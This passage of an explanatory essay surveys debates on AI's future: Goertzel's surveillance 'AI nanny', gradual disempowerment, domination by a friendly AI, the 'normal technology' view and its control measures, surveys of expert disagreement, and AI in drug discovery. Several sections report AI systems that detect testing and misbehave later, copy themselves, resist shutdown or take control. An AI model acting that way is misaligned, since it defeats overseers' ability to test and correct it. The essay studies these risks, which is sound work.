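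The AI researcher Ben Goertzel defended rule by machine in a 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It’s Better Understood?*. He proposed an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with a worldwide surveillance network and a large force of robots. It would stop anyone from building technologies that threatened its work, and it would help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or rapidly raising its intelligence, and would avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.

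Goertzel reasoned that if a few careless people could destroy the world with advanced technology, a guardian that watched everyone might be the only way to survive until somebody understood superintelligence better. Hobbes offered the same bargain, and its value depends on how good the guardian is. Making the guardian's goals permanent would help it keep its promises, but would also make it harder to correct if those promises were badly worded. Goertzel wanted it to listen when thoughtful people said it had misunderstood its goals, though it would still decide whether they were right. The majority rule would give little protection to a minority. Goertzel also wanted the guardian to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI, rather than to people, within 200 years.

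### Handing over power one decision at a time

People could also end up ruled by AI without any guardian taking over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, run its offices and fight its wars, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, leaders will have less reason to care what people want. Citizens might still vote, but leaders would no longer worry about strikes or tax revolts. Some governments that live off oil revenue can ignore their taxpayers for a similar reason.

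Each decision to hand control to an AI can make sense even if the combined result is bad for everyone. Suppose there are 100 towns, and each can save 5 a year by letting an AI manage its affairs. Each time a town does so, all 100 towns lose 0.1 a year, because fewer people learn to run a town and suppliers stop dealing with human officials. A town that hands over control saves 5 and loses only 0.1 from its own decision, so it is better off doing so whatever the others do. But if every town does it, each saves 5 and loses 10. Nobody has seized power, yet any town that took back control alone would be worse off.

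The towns could agree on a limit, and people do sometimes take a task back from machines. In 2006 Dutch activists showed on television how easy it was to tamper with the country's voting machines, and within two years the Netherlands had gone back to paper and pencil. This was easy because plenty of people could still count ballots. Taking back the power grid would have been much harder if nobody had learned to run one for thirty years. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another. For example, companies made rich by AI could lobby for laws that favour more AI, while AI-written media made those laws popular.

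This kind of loss differs from the guardians' rule because people agree to every step. But they can agree to each step without agreeing to the outcome, just as someone can borrow a little more each month without ever deciding to go bankrupt.

### What separates regulation from domination

People already live under many rules for their own good, including speed limits and bans on some pesticides. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination to explain how rule by a superintelligence would be different. For Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to take account of the other's interests, even if it never does interfere. A kind master's slave may do as he likes, but only while the master allows it. Sparrow concludes that people would be unfree even under an AI that loved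 them, and compares them to the pets of a kind owner.

A democratic government can interfere too, but citizens can challenge its decisions in public, take it to court and ultimately overthrow it. Sparrow doubts that anyone could do this to a superintelligence. Even if designers guaranteed its friendliness, he argues, people would still depend on its goodwill as long as it could harm them whenever it chose. They would be free only if it were unable to act against their interests.

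The philosopher Morgan Luck has replied that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad. A family that would otherwise die of a preventable disease might well agree. Sparrow shows that benevolence can't replace freedom, but not that freedom matters more than everything else an AI could provide.

Consent, the right to contest decisions and the ability to reverse them help distinguish legitimate regulation from domination. Consent means little if people don't know what they are agreeing to or fear the consequences of refusing. To contest a decision, they need someone other than the ruler who can overturn it, so an appeal to another copy of the same AI would not be enough. A rule is reversible only if people can still manage without it after repealing it.

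| Arrangement | Consent | Contesting decisions | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax in a democracy | Through elected representatives | In court or at the next election | Parliament can repeal it |
| India's sterilisation drive | Often missing | Voters removed the government in 1977 | The policy could end, but many operations were permanent |
| Asimov's Machines | To economic planning, but not to secret rule | Opponents lose their influence | Nobody can end it |
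| Goertzel's nanny | It avoids what most people would oppose | People can argue with it | Power passes to another AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | To each step, but not to the outcome | Gets harder as people lose influence | Possible while people keep their skills |

An AI could therefore help to make strict climate policy without dominating anyone. It might calculate how much each country could emit and suggest a fair way to share the cost. People would still be in charge if elected governments decided whether to adopt the plan, courts could hear complaints, and engineers could run the power grid without the AI. But each of these safeguards slows climate action, so an AI whose only goal was to protect the climate would have a reason to weaken them.

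In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei worries that people who refuse the benefits of AI, as some now refuse vaccines, could fall far behind everyone else. He doesn't think it would be ethical to coerce them, and would rather try to improve their understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help. That clearly applies to someone who turns down a drug that would lengthen only their own life, but it is less clear what it implies when someone's choices harm others. Even democratic governments coerce people who refuse to limit emissions that flood other people's homes, or who spread a dangerous infection.

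To opt out of AI, people would also need land, food and some protection from people who still used it. The Amish, who avoid much modern technology, live this way in the United States. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to send their children to school after the eighth grade, and the state had to accept the decision. People who wanted to live outside an AI's system would need a court that could rule against the AI and make it obey.

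## Where optimists, pessimists and sceptics part

Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree about whether advanced AI will cure people or kill them, but both expect it to transform the world soon after it arrives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think both sides expect too much of it. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that AI will change society over decades and that people can stay in control of it without any scientific breakthrough. "Normal" here does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

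### AI as a normal technology

Their argument begins with the gap between what a technology can do and what people do with it. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity made little difference to productivity. Factory owners gained little by simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The gains came when they rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

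Hospitals and regulators have good reason to be slow and careful in adopting cleverer AI, because mistakes in complicated systems are hard to spot in advance. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

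Even where mistakes matter less, people take time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used AI that generates text or images, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are two years old, but they show that a product can reach a large share of the population long before people use it for much of their work.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions are also an obstacle to an AI takeover. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. A system that could plan a perfect bank fraud has little power over a bank that has not connected it to its systems. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone could keep power from a very capable system, so they concentrate on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power. A company can restrict a system's access to what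 its task requires, monitor it with simpler programs, and make its actions reversible. The company can also install circuit breakers like those that halt trading when share prices plunge.

On this view, people would not lose control all at once, because organisations hand over important work in stages. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone let such a machine run a factory.

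Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI themselves. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers would not refute the prediction about persuasion, because many people are happy to donate.

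Scott Alexander, a writer who worked on the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, objects that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they are talking about what people can do with tools, not just their biology. But a person using a tool is in control only if she still contributes something. They acknowledge that in chess, a human working with a computer can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. They think few important tasks are like chess, and much of the disagreement is about whether that will remain true.

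### Where slow adoption protects people

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agreed that AI was changing the labour market slowly but still thought it dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. Their reply to him, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), concedes that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal can use a model on the day of its release, even though a hospital may take years to approve the same model for diagnosis.

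Slow adoption delays cures more reliably than it delays attacks, because attackers do not need a regulator's approval. An AI that turned against people would not need approval either. It would still need computers, money, and people or robots to act for it, so the other barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would matter more.

Handing over work in stages protects people only if a dangerous system visibly misbehaves early on. If it has a 10% chance of doing so in each of 30 independent trials, people will catch it 96% of the time. But a system that can tell when people are testing it may pass all 30 and misbehave later. Thousands of companies may also use copies of the same model, so their good experiences are not independent evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use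 other AI systems to help detect it. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies might give AI dangerous powers without the gradual trials that a business would want.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that control alone, without alignment, can make it safe. It also rejects giving low priority to "speculative" risks, Narayanan and Kapoor's term for risks that may turn out to be zero once people know more. An example is the asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Astronomers kept watching it until they could rule out a collision, but nobody yet has comparable measurements for misaligned AI.

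In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticise both people who ignore existing institutions and people who treat them as fixed. One side claims that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and the other replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his colleagues want to know how to make the trials faster. They cite Amodei's compressed century as an example of ignoring institutions, which is a little unfair, because he discusses slow trials at length and hopes AI will help to reform them. The real disagreement is about how much AI can do to remove such obstacles. It could draft a better law on drug trials, for example, but a parliament would still have to pass it.

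### Power and control

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three "doctrines". According to the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence will keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. According to the extinction doctrine, superintelligence will be just as powerful, but its makers will lose control of it, and humanity will die out or permanently lose its power. According to the replacement doctrine, AI will do much of people's work without giving anyone that kind of power or destroying civilisation.

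The view of AI as a normal technology fits the replacement doctrine best. Amodei is harder to place. Amadori and colleagues quote him among supporters of the dominance doctrine because he has suggested that democracies could turn a temporary lead in AI into a lasting one, but he also takes the danger of losing control seriously. His view of how powerful AI will become is closer to Yudkowsky's than to Narayanan's.

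Not all sceptics doubt AI's abilities. The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, who has suggested that AGI may already exist, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" that comes mostly from science fiction. He compares it to the chance of aliens landing tomorrow. Narayanan is less dismissive, and told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that it is valid to worry about threats to humanity's existence.

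### Disagreements on one podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, try to measure what such people disagree about. They used nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, in which Fridman interviews researchers, company heads and other guests, often for two or three hours. Two language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, broke the arguments down into statements about facts, forecasts, causes, values or definitions, and filled in steps the guest had left unsaid. A third model compared their work and made the final decision.

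The models then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, even if the two speakers had never met. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. For those pairs, the models looked for "root" disagreements, which do not depend on any other. If two walkers disagree about whether to take an umbrella because they disagree about whether it will rain, the disagreement about rain is the root.

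| Type of statement | Share of statements in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Speakers therefore disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often as the number of forecasts in their arguments would suggest, and about facts only half as often.

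Koçak and her colleagues compare LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually. He says that inventors have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and that each person's own AI assistant could block manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also thinks discoveries would spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. He says such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, while it kept changing itself.

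Both men regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, whether many good AI systems could contain the failure of a bad one, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to a disaster that nobody survives.

These differences greatly affect the long-term risk. With a constant 1% chance of an unrecoverable failure each year, the chance of one within a century is 63%. If people learn enough from smaller failures to halve the yearly risk every ten years, it falls to about 18%. LeCun's confidence depends on that kind of learning, and Yampolskiy doubts that a superintelligence would allow it.

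The percentages in the table are less reliable than they look. Guests on one American podcast do not represent everyone in the debate, and a single conclusion can appear in dozens of pairs. Koçak and her colleagues allow for this repetition in their margins of error, and disagreements about causes and forecasts are still more common than expected. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they judged them against summaries written by the models and did not check how the models classified the disagreements. Values are especially easy to miss because speakers left more than 40% of them unstated, so the models had to infer them. The method can still detect disputes about values, which account for about a third of the disagreements over whether AI companions can replace human relationships.

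### Eight weeks of argument

Talking directly does not necessarily lead experts to agree. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people for eight weeks. Half were AI experts worried about existential risk, and the rest were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports the results.

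| Group | Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned experts | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

At the end, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Yet both groups thought AI would probably overtake people at most economically important work this century, and they disagreed mainly about what would happen after that.

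The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the most useful questions was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one. A sceptic who multiplied her estimate by ten after bad news would still put the risk at about 1%.

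The groups were much closer when asked about a longer timescale and a wider range of harms. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned experts at 40%. Many of the sceptics therefore had stronger doubts about a disaster happening soon than about one happening at all.

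### Surveys of researchers and the public

Most people who study AI hold some mix of optimism and pessimism. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

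The survey also shows how much such answers depend on the question. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about taking over every occupation, they gave 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. If rewording a question can move the answer by 69 years, a 5% chance of extinction is better evidence that researchers are worried than of how large the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, list a 2024 essay of theirs among the foundations of their view. In it they argue that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, an objection that applies equally to the sceptics' 0.12%.

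The public is more worried than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of adults in 25 countries. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. About half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. Pew did not ask specifically about extinction, so many respondents may have been thinking of jobs or faked videos.

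### Who gains from hope and fear

Some critics think AI companies encourage both the hope and the fear because both make their products sound powerful. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) complains that the industry has set the terms of the debate. The article responds to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, accused large companies of spreading fear of extinction to get rules that would hurt competitors who give their models away.

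Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. The charge also doesn't explain why Turing predicted in 1951, when there was no AI industry to promote, that machines would take control. The motives of company heads are harder to judge, because their calls in 2026 for a slower pace could reduce their sales but could also protect the leading companies from newcomers.

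Promises of cures also attract investors, and sceptics can have their own interests. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away many of its models and would have suffered if strict rules had limited such releases. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book.

If a fire-door salesman says that a building is unsafe, its owner should have it inspected rather than take his word for it. Anyone can check Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete objectives without knowing who funded it. Motives matter much more when an Anthropic researcher says that the chance of extinction within ten years is above 10% and gives no calculation, because listeners have little to go on except his judgement and honesty.

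### Questions that divide the sides

*Does more intelligence solve these problems?* Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most obstacles in time, while Narayanan expects institutions to determine how fast progress comes. Drug development could test these views. If AI produces ten times as many promising drugs but the number of approved treatments hardly rises, Narayanan is probably right about medicine. If trials become shorter and succeed more often, that would support Amodei's forecast. Fast progress in medicine would not show that AI could do the same for hunger or climate change, where success depends more on governments.

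*Will AI systems act against people?* LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree about whether training can give an AI dangerous goals that nobody intended. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to notice bad behaviour and withdraw the systems responsible. Experiments can show whether present systems deceive their users or resist being switched off, and whether better models do so less often, but nobody can run these experiments on a superintelligence before it exists.

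People disagree about whether AI failures would leave a second chance. Aviation became safe partly because each crash did limited damage and investigators could learn from it. People who expect to learn from AI failures in the same way want many organisations to have good defences, including powerful AI of their own. People who expect one decisive failure want only a few closely watched developers to build powerful AI, or none. Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise is unlikely to work, because spreading powerful models widely could release an uncontrollable system, while restricting them to a few companies concentrates power. They add that limits on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known.

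*Are the benefits worth the risk?* People who agree on every forecast could still disagree about this. A man dying of cancer might accept a 5% chance of catastrophe for a good chance of a cure, while his healthy neighbour might refuse it for her children's sake. People might also disagree about whether extinction would be bad only for the eight billion people now alive, or also because future people would never be born. Values may rarely come up in the podcast arguments partly because this question becomes pressing only once people roughly agree on the size of the risk, and someone who puts it at 20% seldom reaches that point with someone who puts it at 0.12%.

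## What AI has achieved against disease

Amodei's forecast is about AI that can run a whole research programme. For about ten years, companies have used much simpler AI to help design drugs, and a few of those drugs are now in late trials. Their results are the best evidence so far of how much AI speeds up medicine. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

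### From target to approval

Most new drugs begin with a target, usually a protein that helps to cause a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that blocks the target or changes how it works, then alter the molecule until the body can absorb and tolerate it. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the usual time from finding a target to choosing a candidate drug at three to five years. After more laboratory and animal tests, the candidate goes into human trials. The tracker gives the FDA's rough figures for each phase.

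| Phase | Main question | People | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to two years |
| 3 | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe in larger numbers? | 300 to 3,000 | One to four years |

The company then applies for approval, and the FDA usually takes six months to a year to decide. The whole process can take 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). That cost includes the money companies lose on drugs that fail. An industry analysis of trials between 2011 and 2020 found that regulators eventually approved about 8% of the drugs that entered phase 1.

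AI could speed up the steps of drug development or pick drugs that are less likely to fail. So far it has clearly saved time only in the laboratory, before trials begin.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has the best claim of any drug to have come from AI. This disease scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it.

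According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib, Its AI-Empowered TNIK Inhibitor* (2026), the company's software ranked possible drug targets by combining measurements from scarred tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and evidence from papers and patents. TNIK, an enzyme involved in scarring and inflammation, ranked first among the proteins Insilico was searching.

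A second program designed molecules to block TNIK. Researchers knew the shape of the part of the enzyme where a drug could attach. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how the AI generated molecules that would bond to one point there and fill a deep pocket with a water-repelling part. Getting from target to candidate drug took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. It usually takes about three to five years.

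Rentosertib's first trial was in 78 healthy people. In a later phase 2a trial, a small early version of phase 2, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports how many patients in each group had medical problems during the trial, whatever the cause.

| Group | Patients | Any adverse event | Serious adverse event |
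|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 13 | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 15 | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 15 | 7 |

The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 in those on placebo. *TechBio 3.0* puts the smallest change that makes a real difference to a patient at about 80 millilitres.

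With so few patients, both averages are very uncertain. AJMC quotes 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the ranges of true values that fit the data) from the paper in *Nature Medicine*: 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. The averages differ by about 119 millilitres, but a rough calculation from these intervals gives a range of about −10 to 250 for the true difference. So the trial, which was mainly a test of safety, does not quite rule out that the drug had no effect on lung capacity.

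Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver injury or dysfunction, four of them while also taking nintedanib, an existing drug for the disease. Only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the highest dose completed the treatment, compared with 88% of those on placebo. When many patients drop out, an average is harder to trust, because those who leave may be the ones doing badly.

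Small trials have misled researchers about this disease before. In a 12-week trial of the drug ziritaxestat in 23 patients, published in 2018, lung capacity rose by 8 millilitres on the drug and fell by 87 on placebo. Two later trials with about 1,300 patients found no benefit, and the companies behind the drug stopped them in 2021.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had taken rentosertib in a phase 3 trial. The company plans to recruit 320 patients at 47 centres in China, treat them for 52 weeks, and compare how fast their lung capacity declines on the drug and on placebo. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial if all goes well. Three years looks optimistic, since the tracker gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

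Insilico began looking for a target in about 2019. If regulators approve the drug in 2030, the whole process will have taken about eleven years, even though AI considerably shortened the first part.

### Zasocitinib and the "AI-discovered" label

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much closer to approval. Takeda, the Japanese company that owns it, says the FDA has accepted its application for priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027.

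Zasocitinib's two main phase 3 trials had 1,801 patients in total, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. After 16 weeks, about 70% of those taking the drug had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. Takeda also tested it against Sotyktu, an existing drug that blocks the same protein. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over two and a half times the share on Sotyktu.

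But many people in the field would not credit AI with the discovery. Nimbus Therapeutics, which found the molecule and sold it to Takeda for $4 billion, used physics-based computer simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Scientists already knew the protein was a good target. Even Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, told the magazine PharmaVoice that he would not call a molecule dating from 2020 the "first AI-approved drug".

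The name matters because finding a better molecule for a proven target is a smaller achievement than finding a new way to treat a disease. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, that will be good evidence that computers help chemists improve molecules, but little evidence about whether AI is better than people at figuring out how diseases work. Rentosertib tests that more directly.

GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, is also in phase 3. Generate Biomedicines used AI to make it bind more tightly to a protein that other asthma drugs block and last longer in the body, so patients need an injection only every six months. According to the tracker, the main results of the drug's two trials, each planned for 786 people, are expected in late 2028 or early 2029.

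### Failures and success rates

Several drugs that companies promoted as products of AI have failed. Exscientia dropped its cancer drug EXS-21546, and BenevolentAI's dermatitis treatment, BEN-2293, failed in a phase 2a trial. According to Century of Bio's *Machine brains and their discontents*, BenevolentAI later laid off 180 employees. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug got no further than an early trial.

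Most drugs fail, so a list of failures proves little without a count of the successes. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results of AI-derived drugs up to the end of 2023. The table compares their count with the FDA's rough figures and the industry analysis of 2011 to 2020.

| Phase | All drugs, FDA | All drugs, 2011–2020 | AI-derived drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% pass | 52% pass | 21 of 24 passed (88%) |
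| 2 | 33% pass | 29% pass | 4 of 10 passed (40%) |
| 3 | 25–30% pass | 58% pass | Too few results |

The two sets of figures for ordinary drugs differ, especially for phase 3, so the size of AI's advantage depends on which set people use. AI-derived drugs seem to do better in phase 1, but that phase mainly tests safety, so a drug can pass it without being effective. Companies that use AI may also have chosen familiar targets, for which unexpected harm is less likely.

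Phase 2 usually gives the first real sign of whether a drug works. Buntz says the 40% success rate is roughly the same as for conventional drugs. With only ten results, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so AI might be making drugs either much more likely to work or less likely to.

If the phase 1 advantage is real but AI-derived drugs do only as well after that as the average drug did between 2011 and 2020, about 13% of those entering trials would win approval instead of 8%. This would be valuable to patients, but it would fall far short of a century of progress in a decade.

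### AlphaFold and Isomorphic Labs

AlphaFold, the protein program for which Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize, is the most famous success of AI in biology. It predicts the folded shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but Google DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* explains that AlphaFold's strength comes from training on narrow, specialised data that scientists had collected over decades. Scientists had determined about 170,000 protein structures by experiment before AlphaFold could predict the rest. Few other parts of biology have such clean data.

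A protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that fits it, but they can't tell from the shape whether blocking the protein will help a patient, and most drugs fail because it doesn't.

Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis runs, grew out of this work in 2021. It uses AI models to predict how proteins interact with possible drugs and how tightly they will bind. In November 2026 it raised $5 billion, which BioSpace called the largest sum in biotechnology history. pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) estimates the company's value at $50 billion. The company had not yet begun a trial in people, though Hassabis had hoped to start one by the end of the year, and it had not published a list of the drugs it was working on.

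The company has raised at least $7.7 billion. An approved drug usually costs $2.6 billion to develop, so that would pay for about three. Investors must therefore expect the company to develop drugs far more cheaply or to sell its technology to many other companies. Hassabis says it is designing molecules "with unprecedented precision and speed". He may be right, but only trials can show whether the molecules work in patients.

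### Who discovered the enzymes?

Rentosertib's makers used AI for particular tasks that people had set, but Amodei's forecast depends on AI that can make discoveries itself. On 23 September 2026 his company, Anthropic, announced such a discovery in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). It said its AI model Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

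Scientists asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. According to Scripps News, 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most promising. One copy noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria; scientists first noticed CRISPR as a repeating DNA pattern too.

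A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their findings, but had used Claude to help write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre had shown it drafts of his dissertation and a paper on the enzymes. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic might have used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

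Mestre admits he can't show that Anthropic took his work. He told CNN he now thinks it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists knew more beforehand, and guided Claude more, than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas pointed out that four of the six people who wrote the report are senior molecular biologists. Claude could also have come across the enzymes in a patent application. A company Mestre had consulted for included them in one in 2023, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. But the application may not have mentioned the repeats, which Mestre's team identified later.

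Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing its exact prompts and a full record of what Claude did. A better test would be whether Claude can find something in data that nobody has studied yet.

If the systems are the same, as Mestre claims, then Claude found a real pattern, which supports one part of Anthropic's announcement. If Claude had no hints, it completed in 21 hours a kind of search that Anthropic says takes an experienced scientist weeks or months. But nobody yet knows what the enzymes do or whether they can edit genes. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work lies in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge".

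Anthropic also had Claude design proteins that would stick to particular targets, and eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that it succeeded for 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where people can check results fairly quickly, such as mathematics. A laboratory can find out within days or weeks whether a protein sticks to its target, but it takes years to find out whether the protein cures anyone.

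### Slow experiments and wrong targets

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty admires Amodei's vision but thinks the main obstacles in biology are physical. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day. Nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which takes up to a week. A protein with 1,000 building blocks needs 3,000 letters of DNA, so at 10 cents a letter, the DNA for each design a laboratory wants to test costs $300. The price per letter has not fallen since 2020.

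Clever researchers also can't predict much about cells, because they lack the right measurements. Even *E. coli*, the most studied bacterium, has hundreds of genes whose function nobody knows. When researchers removed an important gene called *Akt1* from mice, about 40% died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal. McCarty wants faster experiments and better instruments, which he thinks people could develop without AI, though probably more slowly.

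Derek Lowe, a chemist who has spent decades in the drug industry, doubts that laboratory speed matters so much. He argued on his blog in 2021 that the costliest failures come from choosing the wrong target or missing a harmful side effect, and that designing molecules faster does little to prevent either. The success rates support his view. If 100 drugs enter trials and 8 win approval, designing each a year sooner still leaves 92 failures, while doubling the share that pass phase 2 would give about 16 approvals.

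The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar point to Amodei, that most trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei speculated that trials might take only a year once AI was better at designing drugs. Teslo argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that this common view is flawed because a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier.

Rentosertib's phase 3 trial suggests that both are partly right. Each patient takes the drug for one year, but the results are due three years after the trial began. Much of the difference comes from recruiting patients over many months. A better-designed molecule would not make hospitals recruit faster, though a drug with a very large effect would need fewer patients. Better organisation could also save a lot of time, with or without AI.

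### Amodei's reply

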